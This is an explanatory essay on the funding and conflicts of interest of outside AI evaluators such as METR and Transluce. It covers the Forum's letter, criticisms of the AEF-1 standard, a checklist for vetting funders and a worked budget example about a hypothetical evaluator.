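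### The dispute over the AI Evaluator Forum

In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and the heads of several evaluation organisations. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, a group of twelve research organisations.

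The signatories say frontier AI companies should not own or govern evaluators. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they work inside, and their pay should not depend on their findings. The signatories also want companies to admit several evaluators with different expertise and give them the access that senior employees have. Companies should let evaluators publish their findings after a limited time for redactions, and should not punish them for unwelcome results. Evaluators should be confident of their funding even when the results are bad for the company.

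The letter therefore leaves room for quite different policies on money, as the table shows.

| Source of support | METR | Transluce | The Forum's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from AI companies | Refuses | May accept; none by November 2026 | Acceptable if it doesn't depend on the findings |
| Donations from AI company employees | Refuses | Accepts; 38% of 2025 revenue | No specific rule |
| Free computing or tokens | Accepts and discloses | May accept; discloses in the research that uses it | No specific rule |

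Transluce's pilot with OpenAI falls short of the letter's demands on both access and publication. Transluce describes the pilot as a first step and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Still, the Forum's own chair accepted weaker terms, which suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power.

Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the studies of undeclared company links in social media research, doubts that the Forum's members are independent at all. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a system in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. His example is the chief executive of Guidelight, a Forum member, who has worked for OpenAI, for the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, and at a Georgetown research centre that depended on effective altruist money. He asks how people would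 feel if investors in BP and Shell funded the groups that inspected those companies.

Bak-Coleman expected some people to reply that the billionaires had moved their shares into charities, or that former employees had sold theirs. He thinks these replies miss the point, because he is criticising the structure and how it looks to the public, not anyone's motives. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

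People involved in the Forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluations that the Forum published in December 2025. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) calls the standard "full of loopholes" compared with the rules of medical and scientific journals.

AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its four assessors, though Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still has its shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under AEF-1 but could still do the assessment. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter with the experts who write their guidelines. Someone with ties to a competing drug's maker can join the discussion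 but can't vote on the relevant recommendations.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This is his best argument about money, and it applies even to METR, which receives grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. His giving may well reflect fear of AI more than hope of profit, but METR could let readers judge for themselves by listing its large donors' known stakes in the companies it assesses.

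Bak-Coleman's most specific evidence is that one member of METR's team for the Anthropic assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. AEF-1's checklist covers only evaluators who currently work for the company or its direct competitors, so it misses people who have just left or are about to join, and METR could still correctly answer "no". METR disclosed the job discussions in its own report, where Bak-Coleman found them, but disclosure isn't enough here because it leaves someone who hopes to work for a company in a position to judge it. METR could have taken that person off the project.

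The rule for recent employment should be less strict. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to disclose interests from the previous 48 months but doesn't stop them from publishing. A four-year ban on former AI company staff would deprive evaluators of many of the people who understand these systems best, while requiring disclosure for the same period would have almost no drawbacks.

A ban on company money would not have prevented any of these staff conflicts, and it can't give evaluators power over the companies. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. Donors could pay for more METR staff but can't secure its access.

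Publishing more of the evidence would answer many of these criticisms. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for this; Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity. If outsiders can see the evidence, they need to worry less about an evaluator's friends, donors or next job. However, Anthropic's redactions show that companies can prevent this by keeping the most important evidence secret. Evaluators will need to be independent for as long as readers have to rely on their judgement.

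None of Bak-Coleman's examples proves that anyone softened a finding, but he can argue without such proof that the public has reason to doubt the evaluators. His remedies for staff conflicts of interest are easy enough to adopt anyway. His broader objection to the small circle of donors is harder to address, because evaluators that gave up this money would need other funders, and AI companies are the most willing.

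### A procedure for considering a new funder

An organisation can make better decisions if it agrees on a procedure before anyone offers it money. The steps below draw on the policies above and on the failures at Epoch AI and the London School of Economics.

1. Find out where the money comes from. Identify the person or body that will sign the agreement, whose wealth is behind it, and whether that wealth depends on an AI company. Somebody who did not ask for the money should check the answers and write a short note for the board.
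2. List what the funder could gain or lose from the research. Include its interest in a competitor's results, since a company may enjoy a harsh report on its rival.
3. Look at how the funder behaves elsewhere, especially towards critics, former grantees and its own staff.
4. Check the law and any official guidance. The Charity Commission for England and Wales, for example, expects trustees to start from the position that they will accept a donation. They should refuse it if the law requires this, or if they decide that accepting would do the charity more harm than good.
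5. Negotiate the contract before announcing the partnership or hiring anyone. Walking away becomes much harder afterwards.
6. Set a limit on how much income may come from one source, and count everything connected to that source.
7. Disclose the funder's name, the amount and the main terms, both on the organisation's website and in every report the money could affect.
8. Review the arrangement every year, and decide in advance what would make the organisation leave.

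The contract needs the clauses on scope, publication, review and termination that protect any paid evaluator. It should also give the evaluator the right to reveal when redactions affected its conclusions. METR and Transluce have won this right from Anthropic and OpenAI, so other evaluators can cite that precedent. The evaluator also needs permission to name the funder from the first day, which Epoch AI lacked.

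The evaluator and the company should sign one agreement for payment and another for access to models and data, so that the company can't threaten both at once. The evaluator should own its tests and keep them away from the people who train the company's models. If the company ends the contract early, it should pay for finished work and for several more months. An evaluator could also ask for a way to take disputes to people senior to its contacts at the company, as Transluce can with OpenAI. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends both clear routes for raising concerns and detailed public reports at least once a quarter. Regular deadlines would make it harder for a company to delay an awkward report.

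No percentage of company income is safe for every organisation. One way to set a limit is to ask whether the organisation could survive without the money for as long as it would take to find a replacement:

largest annual payment = reserves × 12 ÷ months needed to replace the funder

A group with $1.5 million in reserves that needs a year to find a new funder should take no more than $1.5 million a year from one source. If it needs 18 months, the limit falls to $1 million. This limit ensures only that the group can afford to lose the funder. It won't satisfy readers who object to any company money.

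### An offer of 30% of the budget

Suppose an evaluator called Fernhill has 24 staff, costs $6 million a year to run and has $1.5 million in reserves. One of its donors has just left, so it expects only $4.2 million next year, including $600,000 from employees of a company whose models it tests. The company offers to cover the $1.8 million shortfall, which is 30% of the budget, but wants the right to approve Fernhill's publications and to cancel the funding with 30 days' notice.

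The company and its employees would then provide $2.4 million, or 40% of the budget. Both sources could disappear together if the company's shares crashed or a report made Fernhill unpopular at the company. Fernhill thinks it would need a year to replace them, so the formula limits their combined funding to $1.5 million. Since employees already give $600,000, Fernhill could accept up to $900,000 from the company, half of what the company has offered.

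| | Accept the offer | Accept with changes | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from the company | $1.8 million | $0.9 million | Nothing |
| Total budget | $6.0 million | $5.1 million | $4.2 million |
| Jobs lost, out of 24 | None | About 4 | About 7 |
| Share from the company and its employees | 40% | 29% | 14% |
| Time the reserves could replace that share | 7.5 months | 12 months | 30 months |

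Accepting the offer as it stands would let Fernhill keep all its staff. If Fernhill is the only outside group with the skills to test the company's models for some serious danger, losing seven people could mean nobody does this work properly. But the company could block an unwelcome report, and readers who knew this would have little reason to trust a favourable one. Fernhill might also lose other donors. If two who each give $500,000 left in protest, accepting would leave it only $800,000 better off than refusing, and it would depend on the company even more.

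If Fernhill accepted with changes, it would lose about four jobs and probably spend several weeks negotiating. In return, it would get a right to publish, six months' notice and a fixed fee that doesn't depend on its findings. It would disclose the payment in every report on models from the company or its competitors. Critics could still fairly point out that Fernhill relied on the company, and the company could still decline to renew.

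It would be worse for Fernhill to have the company pay for something else, such as software, so that Fernhill could call its evaluations unpaid. The company would have the same power to withdraw the money, readers would find the connection harder to see, and the arrangement could break the Forum's rule against other significant business with a company under evaluation.

A better option would be for the company to pay into a pooled fund, which would then choose the evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a fund for frontier AI companies, with the Frontier Model Forum helping to start it. But Fernhill has to pay salaries next month and can't count on the fund existing by then.

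Refusing the money would mean cutting about seven jobs, unless Fernhill quickly found another donor. It would protect Fernhill's reputation and might make other donors more willing to give. Fernhill would still not be fully independent, because the company could withdraw access to its models and the company's employees would still provide 14% of the budget.

Fernhill should ask for the changes and refuse the money if the company insists on approving publications. An evaluator that can't publish unfavorable results is of little use to the public, however many people it employs. Fernhill could compromise on smaller points, such as a longer period to review drafts. It can bargain hard because it would still have 17 staff if the talks failed. A group that would have to close without the money would find it much harder to refuse, so it needs to agree on its limits before it runs short of funds.
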